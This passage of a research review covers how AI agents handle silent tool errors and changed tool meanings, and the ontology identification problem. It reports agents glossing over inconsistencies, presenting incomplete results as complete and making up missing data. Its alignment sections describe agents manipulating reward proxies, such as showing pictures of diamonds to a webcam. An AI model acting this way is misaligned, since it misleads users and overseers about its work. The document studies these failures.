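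Depending on the model, agents noticed 21% to 34% of the silent errors and 47% to 59% of the explicit ones. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as noticing only if it identified the anomaly and acted on it. That stricter definition probably explains part of the gap between their figures and Kraishan's, since even their rate for explicit errors is much lower.

The rates also depended on what was wrong:

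| What the researchers changed | Cases | Noticed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category, to a broader or narrower one | 17 | 10% | 14% |
| A category, to a neighbouring one | 20 | 12% | 20% |
| A number, to a neighbouring range | 32 | 34% | 22% |
| A phrase, to a similar one with a different business meaning | 40 | 23% | 31% |
| An attribute, such as a preference in a user's profile | 35 | 27% | 48% |
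| A person or thing, to a similar but wrong one | 23 | 26% | 51% |

A wrong category may look odd only in context. In one run, the researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from finance and stocks to pets and cats. GLM-5.2 treated this as strong evidence that the user liked pets. It then looked up summaries of the user's videos, which were about comedy, daily life and public speaking and contained nothing about pets. The model treated the lack of finance content as further support for that conclusion and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

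### Telling the user

There is less evidence on whether agents tell the user about wrong tool results. Kraishan's measure relied on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. In some trials, the agent glossed over an inconsistency when it reported to the user.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for existing faults instead of injecting them. They examined 15 scientific resources connected to ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI agents, and confirmed 91 silent failures. Missing data was the most common problem. For example, a service might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent might present them as the complete set.

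The agent usually told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but it often didn't say that results might be incomplete. Singh and colleagues didn't report how often it left this out. They built their tests around suspected faults, so the 91 failures don't show how often such faults occur in ordinary use.

A report to the user can be valuable even if the agent doesn't know what is wrong, because the user may recognise the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu runs. People reading the system's output caught about 70% of them, while its 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. This comparison is biased against the tests, because Wu studied only failures that had got past the automated checks. Even so, the failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

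In one of these incidents, a logging fault put error messages into stored text that a language model was due to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. The original error message would have been more useful to the user than this fluent analysis.

### Recovering

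In the shopping experiment, an agent could recover by calling the tool again. When an agent noticed the error, it gave a correct final answer in 66% of runs if it called the tool again and in 39% if it did not. But agents repeated the call in only 147 of about 1,575 runs with a silent error. They got the correct value in 87 of those runs and a result that matched neither the correct nor the wrong value in the other 60.

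An agent could receive the correct value and still not use it. In one run, Zhang and colleagues shifted the start and end times that a tool returned for a broadcast by 140 seconds. After the next tool call failed for an unrelated reason, the agent called the earlier tool again and received the correct times. Later, it found no data on the broadcast's opening stage, so it made up a ten-minute window for that stage and gave an answer about the wrong viewer comment.

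The researchers also tested a fix on three models by adding a step in which the model considered whether to trust each result before using it. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but gave only slightly more correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but gave no more correct answers than before.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, studied how agents recover from tool faults, using a benchmark named ToolMaze. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task once without a fault and once with each of four faults, making 2,000 test cases. A fault produced either an error message or a wrong value in a valid format, and it either happened once or lasted. To recover, an agent could repeat the call, switch to an equivalent tool or, if there was no alternative, stop and report the failure.

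The table shows how often nine models recovered on average. Their instructions warned that tools might fail and outlined what to do.

| | Fault happens once | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong value in a valid format | 28% | 18% |

The warning helped some models a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. With a lasting silent fault, it completed 6% without the warning and 25% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the warning raised its completion rate from 9% to 34%.

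Kraishan also tried a warning, adding one line that asked two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but they noticed wrong values about as often as before. The model in the calculator experiment had only one result to judge, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem in the middle of a longer plan. Zhu and colleagues' warning came with instructions on how to recover, which may be why it worked in long tasks.

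In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that checks each tool result and attaches a note to suspicious ones. The note describes the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a later experiment, a general warning attached to every result had no detectable effect by itself, but adding the list of tools raised the completion rate by 11 percentage points.

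Increasing model size may not solve the problem quickly. Zhu and colleagues compared six models with published weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of fault-free tasks completed rose by about 18 percentage points, but the recovery rate rose by only about 5 points. These estimates are rough because the study compared only six models, which came from several developers and differed in training as well as size.

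### Finishing the task with a wrong value

An agent can also finish a task without noticing a wrong tool result or recovering from it. Suppose a user asks it to book the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon and tell a colleague, Ana, what it cost. The flight-search tool used to return fares in dollars but now returns them in euros, with each euro again worth $1.25.

| Flight | Actual fare | Number the agent receives |
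|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | 144 |
| B | $210 | 168 |
| C | $260 | 208 |

The agent chooses flight A, which is the cheapest in either currency. The booking tool charges $180 but returns only a confirmation number. The agent then writes to Ana that the flight cost $144. An automatic test checks that the agent booked flight A and sent Ana a message. The agent did both, so it passes. But if Ana repays the traveller the amount in the message, the traveller loses $36.

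The change of unit makes the message wrong but does not affect the booking, which depends only on the order of the fares. The controller that heats the coldest room likewise depends only on the order of the temperatures. If the user had set a limit of $150, the agent would have exceeded it by booking flight A, and a test that compared the actual fare with the limit would have caught the error.

Panthi and Abdelfattah found the same pattern when they injected faults modelled on Wu's incidents. Without the notes, two DeepSeek models still completed 65% to 68% of the 80 tasks. In 122 of these runs, the wrong value was distinctive enough to trace by searching later tool calls and the final answer. The search found it in 27 of those runs, and the agent still completed the task in 17 of the 27. The search matched only exact copies, so it would have missed wrong values that the agent had rounded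 or reworded.

Kraishan's measure of recovery has the same weakness. It compares the state of the simulated world at the end of a run with its state after a fault-free run. A wrong value that the agent only reads and passes on to the user leaves that state unchanged, so the measure cannot detect it. By this measure, agents recovered from 60% of the wrong values, but two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63% of the time.

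Zhang and colleagues judged the final answer instead and found much clearer damage. Depending on the model, agents answered correctly in 72% to 83% of runs when the tool returned the right value, 51% to 56% when it returned an explicit error, and 28% to 40% when the error was silent. These figures may be somewhat low because the language model that graded the answers was stricter than human readers, but it graded all three versions the same way.

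Some wrong values don't change the outcome. In one case, the two values for average viewing time were 64 and 77 seconds, both above the relevant 60-second threshold. Using the wrong value would have changed the business result in 87% of all cases, but in only 66% of those with a wrong number.

### What an automatic checker caught

Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker is an ordinary program with no language model. It learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive, that a currency field contains only certain codes, or that one number is a fixed linear function of another. It then flags any result that breaks a rule.

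To test the checker on faults it had not been designed for, they had someone who had not seen its rules write eight types of fault based on Wu's incidents. In the runs with one of the DeepSeek models, the checker caught 25 of 30 faults (83%) that a rule about structured values could express, but only 6 of 27 (22%) that corrupted the content of plausible text. It also caught 4 of 19 other faults, for an overall rate of 46%. These figures do not measure how often the agents themselves noticed the faults.

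| Fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Fields shifted by one position | 8 of 10 |
| Out-of-date status | 7 of 10 |
| Error page in place of the content | 3 of 10 |
| Text cut off at a length limit | 0 of 8 |

A change of unit could easily get past such rules, even though it affects structured values. The fares in euros are still positive numbers, so they would pass unless the result also contained a currency code the checker had not seen before. A rule that the total is always three times the price of one ticket would break only if the tool converted one of the two numbers and not the other.

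### Wrong values and changed meanings

In most of the injected faults, the convention stays the same and the tool returns a value that is wrong under it, such as a calculator returning 21 when the answer is 25. After a change of meaning, the value is correct under the new convention. For example, 40 is a correct price if the tool now reports prices in euros.

You often can't tell from a single result whether a number is wrong or in a new unit. Kraishan changed numbers by up to 60%, about as much as the switch to kilometres changed the taxi distances. As with the taxis, the clue to a new unit is that it changes every result.

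| Injected fault | Source | Change of meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| A digit or sign changed in a calculator's answer | Sun and colleagues | No |
| A number moved, or an item dropped from a list, in one result | Kraishan | No |
| A number moved to a neighbouring range | Zhang and colleagues | No |
| A category replaced by a broader or narrower one | Zhang and colleagues | Looks like one, but affects a single value |
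| Fields shifted by one position | Panthi and Abdelfattah | Yes, because each position now holds a different field |

The shifted fields come from one of Wu's incidents. A program read a language model's output by line number, taking one line as the title, the next as another field and so on. The model occasionally left out a line, which moved every later line up one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. Each line was correct, but its position no longer meant what the program assumed.

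The category changes are harder to classify. If a tool's owners redrew its categories so that articles about shares moved from "finance" to a broader "business" label, an agent would see much the same thing as in the shopping experiment. But the experiment changed only one value, so an agent could in principle notice that the label did not fit the tool's other labels. It would not have that clue if the owners had relabelled everything.

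*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) is the closest test of a wrong unit, but it placed the error in the model's reasoning instead of a tool result. It inserted wrong unit conversions into the steps of a worked solution and asked models to continue. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. GPT-4o mini, for example, continued from a converted value and gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds. The paper advises caution because many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer. Models that handled units well tended to return to the units in the question, which an agent can do only if someone has stated the unit.

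Repeating a call is also much less useful after a lasting change of convention. If a tool has switched to euros, a second call for the share price returns 40 again, and the agent may take the agreement as confirmation. The same would happen after an update to the tool's own definition. RITE's simulated tools, by contrast, replay clean recordings, so none of the 147 runs with a repeated call got the original wrong value back. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and left lasting faults to future work.

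ToolMaze is closer to this situation because half of its silent faults persist, and agents recovered from only 18% of those even with a warning. But when a task offered equivalent tools, the fault affected only the one the agent tried first, so switching to another gave a correct answer. Switching wouldn't work if both tools took their prices from the same supplier and the supplier had changed the currency.

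## Tool updates that give the same call a different effect

The meaning of an agent's request to a tool can change, just as the meaning of a tool's result can. In the earlier notation, the agent now writes the signal *x*, and the tool applies the rule *d* that turns *x* into an action. An update to the tool changes *d* but not *x*, much as Knight's old and new code did different things with the same flag.

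Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A server sends the agent a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and permitted inputs. To call a tool, the agent sends the tool's name and the input values.

### A repository that is public in one version and private in the next

GitHub's server has a tool that creates a repository, a store for a project's code. Its "private" field is optional. In version 1.3, leaving the field out created a public repository that anyone could read. The developer SamMorrowDrums (2026) warned in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that agents could accidentally expose source code this way. GitHub (2026) published version 1.4 on 17 June 2026, and the same call now creates a private repository.

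| "private" field in the call | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| left out | public | private |
| true | private | private |
| false | public | public |

An upgrade from 1.3 to 1.4 does little harm, since at worst somebody who wanted a public repository gets a private one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied the reverse, a rollback from 1.4 to 1.3. Suppose an agent reads the description in version 1.4, wants a private repository named project-x, and correctly leaves the field out, so the call contains only the name. While the call waits for the user's approval, the server's operators find a fault in version 1.4 and go back to 1.3. The user then approves the call, and version 1.3 creates a public repository. Knight's engineers made the same kind of mistake when they restored the old code but kept sending it the new orders.

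The call does not record which release's description the agent had read. Its protocol version identifies only the message format. A gradual update can cause the same problem without a rollback, because old and new copies of the server run side by side. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, any copy can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a program that distributed calls at random. Every call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 produced a request for a public repository. They recorded the requests locally, so no real repositories were created. In another test, they held the calls while a routine update replaced every copy of 1.4 with 1.3. All the held calls then produced requests for public repositories.

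The Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that servers notify subscribed agents when the list of tools changes, but a notice does not rewrite a call that is already waiting. Kim and Kang gave GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, an invented tool that sent something to a safe recipient if the agent named none. While each call waited for permission, they changed the default recipient and sent the notice. The software running the agent kept the original call, and the tool used the new recipient in all 12 cases.

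Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud service had a similar change. Release beta.32 added an option that controls whether a new Redis database accepts connections from the public internet. Public access is off by default in beta.32, whereas the previous release, beta.31, turns it on. Kim and Kang wrote calls for beta.32 that left the option out, and tested them with 30 database names. The calls requested a database with public access disabled when run on beta.32, but enabled when run on beta.31.

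An agent can avoid the GitHub problem by always writing "private: true", which has the same effect in both versions. Setting the option explicitly is less reliable for Azure, because the older code does not use the network option.

### When the description stays the same

A program that compared tool descriptions would have detected GitHub's change. The old text was "Whether repo should be private", and GitHub added that the field defaults to true when the agent leaves it out. The program would have had to compare the descriptions after the wait, just before sending the call.

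Other updates change only the code behind a tool's description. Kim and Kang tested a server for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. In an older release, its comparison tool could wrongly treat an input as a command option and create a file. The next release they tested rejects the same input. They also tested DBHub, which connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 let a call change a database in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 blocks the same call. The relevant description was the same before and after each update.

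Both updates fixed security holes, so the call's intended meaning did not change. They are better evidence that a tool's behaviour can change without its description showing it than that developers often redefine calls without saying so. As with GitHub, the user still faces the risk that a call approved for the safe release could run on the unsafe one.

A call's effect can also change without any relevant difference in the code. In one example, an agent connected to a tool called OpenClaw asked for a list of tasks without specifying anything else. The list was empty in the session where the agent wrote the call. After a reconnection to another session, the same call referred to that session's list and returned the task on it.

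Tool descriptions are often incomplete even before an update. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that only 15.2% of 721,320 input fields in public interface descriptions had any restriction a program could check.

### Tying a call to the release it was written for

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, keeps a record of what the agent saw when it wrote the call. It works as follows:

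1. The host, which is the program running the agent, saves the tool description along with a signed record of the exact release and settings behind it.
2. The host attaches the signed record to the call without altering the tool name or inputs. A gateway between the agent and the tools checks the record.
3. The gateway sends the call to that exact release as long as the release is in service.
4. When operators retire a release, it accepts no new calls but finishes those it has started. The gateway waits until this is complete before it considers a successor, because a release that has stopped answering may still have acted on a call.
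5. A successor can take over a waiting call only if the host had recorded it when the agent wrote the call, with evidence that this call would stay within its approved effects.
6. Just before the tool acts, a final check confirms that the right release is running.

If no recorded release can accept the call, the call stops. The agent must then write a new call from the tool's current description, and the user may have to give approval again.

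To judge whether a successor is safe for a particular call, the method requires that

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects,

where ⊆ means "are all included in". For each tool, people write and review rules that predict its effects from its source code, so the first part depends on their work. A program checks the second part for each call. If the user has approved a private repository named project-x and the call leaves out the "private" field, the prediction for version 1.3 is a public repository, which is outside the approval. If the call includes "private: true", the prediction is a private repository, and version 1.3 may carry it out.

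Kim and Kang compared this with three simpler policies. They wrote calls for version 1.4, retired that version and made 1.3 the only possible replacement. They ran each type of call three times.

| Policy | Calls with "private: true" completed | Calls without the field completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the replacement for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
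| Accept the replacement for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The six calls show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how many calls it would save in ordinary use. That depends on how often an update arrives while calls are waiting.

Kim and Kang wrote prediction rules for four tools and tested them on 32 official releases. The rules handled 29 releases without changes. The method passed the other three, all from DBHub, to a human reviewer because the developers had reorganised the code. The researchers chose the releases around known changes of behaviour, so 29 out of 32 is not an estimate of how often the rules would work on releases in general.

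On a single machine, the checks took less than a millisecond. Across three cloud machines, they added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call. With 32 calls running at once, the system worked at 62.7% of its normal rate. If the registry that tracks the releases goes down, all calls stop.

The method also depends on operators recording, for each release, every setting and outside service that could alter a call's effect, because the gateway would not detect a change in one they had left out. The policy on successors is strict too. The host completed all three waiting calls when it had recorded version 1.5 in advance as a safe successor to 1.4, but none when the same evidence arrived after the agent had written the call. Kim and Kang accept that some organisations may prefer to approve any future release that meets the same conditions.

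### Checking the assumptions in a stored procedure

Agents also reuse written procedures, called skills, for jobs such as deploying a service or writing tests. A skill can be months old, so it may have been written for releases that no longer exist. Checking every link, version number and setting in it would produce many false alarms, because some of them don't affect whether the procedure works. For example, an old package version may break the procedure if an installation command requires it, but not if only a comment mentions it.

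*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a program that first separates these two kinds of mention. Pattern-matching rules find explicit references such as web addresses, package versions and configuration files. A language model then adds assumptions that the rules missed and labels each one as operational, meaning that the procedure depends on it, or incidental. SkillGuard checks only the operational ones against a list of known changes or live sources such as package registries. Fan and colleagues call these assumptions contracts, although nobody has agreed to them, unlike the data contracts that some teams make with each other.

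The tests of SkillGuard used skills with known changes and 599 controls, in which either nothing had changed or the change did not affect the procedure. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the controls. The table compares it with other methods.

| Method | Relevant changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 30% | 0% |
| Checking every value without sorting them first | 30% | 40% |
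| Extraction by a language model in one pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard, with the best of five language models | 76% | 0% |

Text comparison raised no false alarms either, so SkillGuard's main advantage over it is that it found more of the changes. The share it found depended heavily on the language model, and with the weakest of the five, SkillGuard found only 24%.

A harder test used 49 real skills without a list of known changes. SkillGuard flagged 14 of them, including 12 of the 22 that the researchers had already identified as out of date, and missed the other ten. They later decided that the remaining two flags were also correct, but one concerned a documentation link that now redirected to another page, which may be harmless by their own distinction. They kept the lower figure, 12 correct flags out of 14, as their main result.

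A language model repaired outdated skills much more often when its prompt included what had changed. It repaired 2 of 20 when the prompt said only that the skill was out of date, 12 of 20 (60%) with a plain description of the change, and 25 of 32 (78%) with SkillGuard's report of the failed assumption. The difference between 60% and 78% is not statistically significant in samples this small. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which does not prove that the skill works.

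SkillGuard found all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers. It found six of nine configuration changes, three of five schema changes and two of three changes to how users log in, but repaired none of the login changes. A new login method may require different steps, so replacing one value with another is not enough.

A changed default is also likely to be hard to detect. If a skill creates a GitHub repository without mentioning "private", it contains no value for the pattern-matching rules to find. The language model might still infer that the skill relies on the default, but Fan and colleagues warn that their method can miss implicit assumptions.

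### Code repairs that pass their checks and still behave wrongly

When developers know an interface has changed, they can ask a language model to repair the affected program and then test the repair. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tests let a wrong repair through. They built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database program SQLite. Some of these changes cause an error message, but others only alter the result.

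Python's sum() function now adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a program's totals may no longer match those stored in a ledger. The old and new versions both return 0.75 for 0.5 and 0.25, but for ten payments of 0.1, the old version returns 0.9999999999999999 and the new one returns 1.0. A developer who tested a repair only on 0.5 and 0.25 would miss the change, just as a technician who tested the thermostat's new sensor only at −40 would miss the change of unit, because −40 is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

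In the main experiment, each repair was a combination of ready-made code fragments, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and judge it on hidden inputs. On average, 41.0% of the wrong repairs would have passed a release test that used only typical inputs. When they added one input that they had written from the release note to exercise the documented change, this fell to 6.5%. The test still rejected only 1.0% of correct repairs.

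Running the old program on the old version of the software gave the correct answer for each added input. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, could also write the inputs from the release note without seeing the program. With up to three of the model's inputs per task, 7.0% of wrong repairs passed.

The researchers also asked the model to mark any input for which the old answer should no longer apply. When they excluded the marked inputs, 15.7% of wrong repairs passed, because the model had tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change. Agents have a similar difficulty recognising wrong tool results, although here the model had been given the release note.

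Some wrong repairs are much harder to catch. Chen and colleagues added code fragments that gave the old program's answers on typical inputs but could fail on others. A per-task average of 16.8% of the wrong repairs that used these fragments passed even with the extra input. Many set a limit slightly wrong or applied a fix to too many cases, and a single test value can easily miss such errors.

In a later experiment, the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input, and its percentages are averages across the documented changes.

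| Model | Wrong programs | Passed with typical inputs | Passed with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but almost half of them passed. The figure is uncertain because it comes from only 23 programs. Still, it suggests that a test that works well on a weaker model's mistakes may miss many of a stronger model's.

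The models' own tests were not a good substitute. They rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's, because the models had predicted the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the hidden inputs. They had GPT-5.6-luna audit the rules for judging a repair, and it flagged the rules for 34 of the 73 tasks, often as too strict. Removing the checks that led to most of those flags changed no verdicts, but a few disputes over how to classify the changes are unresolved.

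The method also needs a release note that describes the change and an old version that still runs. The researchers had both, because they worked with published software installed on their own machines. They did not test web services, where users often cannot run the old version once the provider has replaced it.

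## Carrying a goal over to a new description of the world

When an agent replaces its own model of the world, its goal may still refer to things in the old model, and someone then has to work out what those things are in the new one. A developer who repairs a program after an update can often read a release note and run the old version for comparison, but the agent may have no release note and no old version to run.

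In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended, the problem of carrying a goal over to a new description of the world is called the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

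Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which every model of the world has to predict. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, maximising a reward it receives as an input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and an agent might manipulate it. The thermostat judged by its own log had a similar weakness.

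### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc keeps the old goal and translates the new states. Let *O*₀ be the old ontology and *O*₁ the new one, and let *U* be a utility function that gives each state of *O*₀ a score. A map φ takes each new state to the old state it corresponds to. The translated goal is *U*∘φ, which means "apply φ, then *U*". If φ splits a new state between several old ones, the new state gets the weighted average of their scores:

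(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*), summed over the old states *t*.

The map runs from new states to old ones because the agent now plans in terms of new states and needs a score for each. The merged hospital codes similarly turned new records into inputs an old model could use.

Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a command, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. For each command *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state.

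De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to such a match.

This leads to a search for maps that let each model simulate the other. The search needs a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. To predict the effect of a command in the new model, you take a new state, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result, and translate that back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, *T*₁ˣ. The old model's sensor predictions for the translated state, *A*₀φ, should also be close to *A*₁, and the same should hold in the other direction. The best pair of maps minimises the total mismatch:

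Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

Here *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) measures how badly *Q* approximates *P*. For each starting state, it adds up *p* × log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a probability in *P* and *q* is the corresponding one in *Q*. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if *P* and *Q* are the same and infinite if something possible under *P* has probability zero under *Q*. The sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation rather than the formula printed in the paper, which has an extra factor in each of these terms that makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply.

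### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor that its model divides into four places. The agent can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into an end wall. Its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so *U* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

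In the old corridor, place 4 was both the right end and three steps from the left end. In the new one, three steps from the left end is one step short of the right end. De Blanc thinks the right end is the most plausible place for the agent to stand, and that stopping one step short of it would be a far-fetched choice.

A computer search that started from random maps found several solutions. The table shows the best φ from ten runs, with the resulting utility.

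| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method chooses the right end, as de Blanc had hoped. It splits the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places.

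The translation is not exact because the old model has too few places, four, to represent each of the five new ones separately. In the new model, moving right from the middle place always leads to place 4. Making the same prediction through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for place 5 and 14% for place 3. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle place is recovered only 28% of the time.

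The inaccuracy does no harm here because the goal concerns an end place. If the goal had been to stand in old place 3, the same φ would have given new place 4 a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. It is hard to say whether 0.5 would be right, since the old goal never distinguished these places. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies.

### A corridor whose ends trade symbols

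The corridor is symmetrical, so only the sensor symbols and the movement commands distinguish its ends under φ. De Blanc assumes these are fixed and leaves the question of replaced sensors or motors to others. The following extension, which is not in de Blanc's paper, shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose an agent has a correct model of the five-place corridor and starts in the middle. Someone may have swapped the two end symbols, the two movement commands, or both. The agent sends the command "right" three times.

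| What was swapped | Places reached | Symbols received | Fits the old model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 5, 5 | neither, right end, right end | yes |
| End symbols | 4, 5, 5 | neither, left end, left end | no |
| Movement commands | 2, 1, 1 | neither, left end, left end | no |
| Both | 2, 1, 1 | neither, right end, right end | yes |

If only the end symbols have changed, the agent can detect the swap by moving, because its old model rules out reaching the left end by moving right. It still can't tell whether the symbols or the commands have changed, since both changes produce the same readings. To reach the real right end, it would have to send "right" if the symbols had changed and "left" if the commands had.

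If both have changed, every reading fits the old model. The agent settles at the left end while its sensor reports the right end, so it calculates that it has achieved its goal.

De Blanc's method would not help, even if the agent discarded its model and learned a new one from scratch. The new model would have the same structure as the old one, and φ would match the place that produces the "right end" symbol with the old right end, giving a total mismatch of zero. The correct map would match the real right end with the old right end, but its mismatch would be infinite, because the real right end now produces a symbol that the old model rules out at the right end.

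The general limit applies whenever you can pair each state of the changed system with a state of the old model so that every command and symbol has the same probability in both. If the starting states are also a pair, then for any sequence of commands,

*P*(symbols | commands, changed system) = *P*(symbols | commands, old system).

No experiment that uses only those commands and symbols can distinguish the two systems. An agent that initially assigned a 1% probability to a double swap would still assign it 1% after a million moves, because each observation is equally likely whether or not the swap happened.

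Detecting the change requires a reliable source of information that does not pass through the swapped symbols or commands. This could be a person standing at the right end, or a thermometer if the old model specified that the right end is warmer.

Exact mirror symmetry is probably rare in practice. A lamp visible only from place 2 would be enough to reveal the double swap, since the agent would see it after a command that should have taken it the other way. But an asymmetry helps only if the agent's sensors register it, so a system with few sensors is more likely to miss the swap.

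### The diamond maximiser

The corridor has five states, and its designer can list them all. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment website started by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an agent whose designers have no such list. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

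Finding those atoms in the agent's model is much harder. AIXI considers every computer program that might predict its sensor data. The best program might contain a detailed model of every atom, but the designers would not know where in the program to look or what format the model used. They can interpret only the program's output, which has to match the data from a webcam. If they rewarded AIXI for webcam images of diamonds, it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

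Suppose the designers allow only models they can understand. They know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so they require every model to consist of indivisible atoms, and they represent each carbon atom as a type-6 object. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.

Experiments then show that atoms have parts. The agent can't accept this because atoms are indivisible in all of its permitted models. The simplest permitted model that fits the results is an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it is unclear what the agent would actually do.

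An agent that can adopt nuclear physics faces the utility rebinding problem. It seems common sense for the agent to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons and keep counting carbon atoms, but according to the article, there is no known formula that would produce this behaviour. De Blanc's criterion is such a formula for small models, but it requires a finite list of states in both the old and new models.

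Rebinding can also require a decision about values. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but has two extra neutrons. The old goal did not cover this case, because the people who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. Arbital compares this case with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. Knowing everything about a chimpanzee's brain would not by itself answer that question.

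An agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. It might think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. Even a more efficient way of representing diamonds could break a goal that relied on the old one.

### Describing the target, tracing causes or asking

One proposal is to describe diamond well enough that a program can search each new model for it. The program might look for objects made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each bound to four others like itself. The designers would still have to understand each new model well enough to guess how it represents such an object, and they could not have written this description before anyone knew about protons. Requiring six neutrons also excludes carbon-14, perhaps without the designers noticing. A looser description, such as "things bound to four similar things",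 would include silicon crystals.

Another proposal is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as whatever caused them. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* illustrates the difficulty with a strawberry example. When a teacher holds up a strawberry, the agent receives only pixels. The teacher means "the thing that caused these pixels", but the agent may learn "pixels like these" and later satisfy its goal with a photograph.

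Even an agent that looks for the causes of its data has to choose among several, since the lighting, the camera and the teacher's hand all helped to produce the image. The article on diamonds also describes a worry that it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If an agent can reason about distant superintelligences that might be simulating it, those superintelligences could influence which cause of its data it considers most probable.

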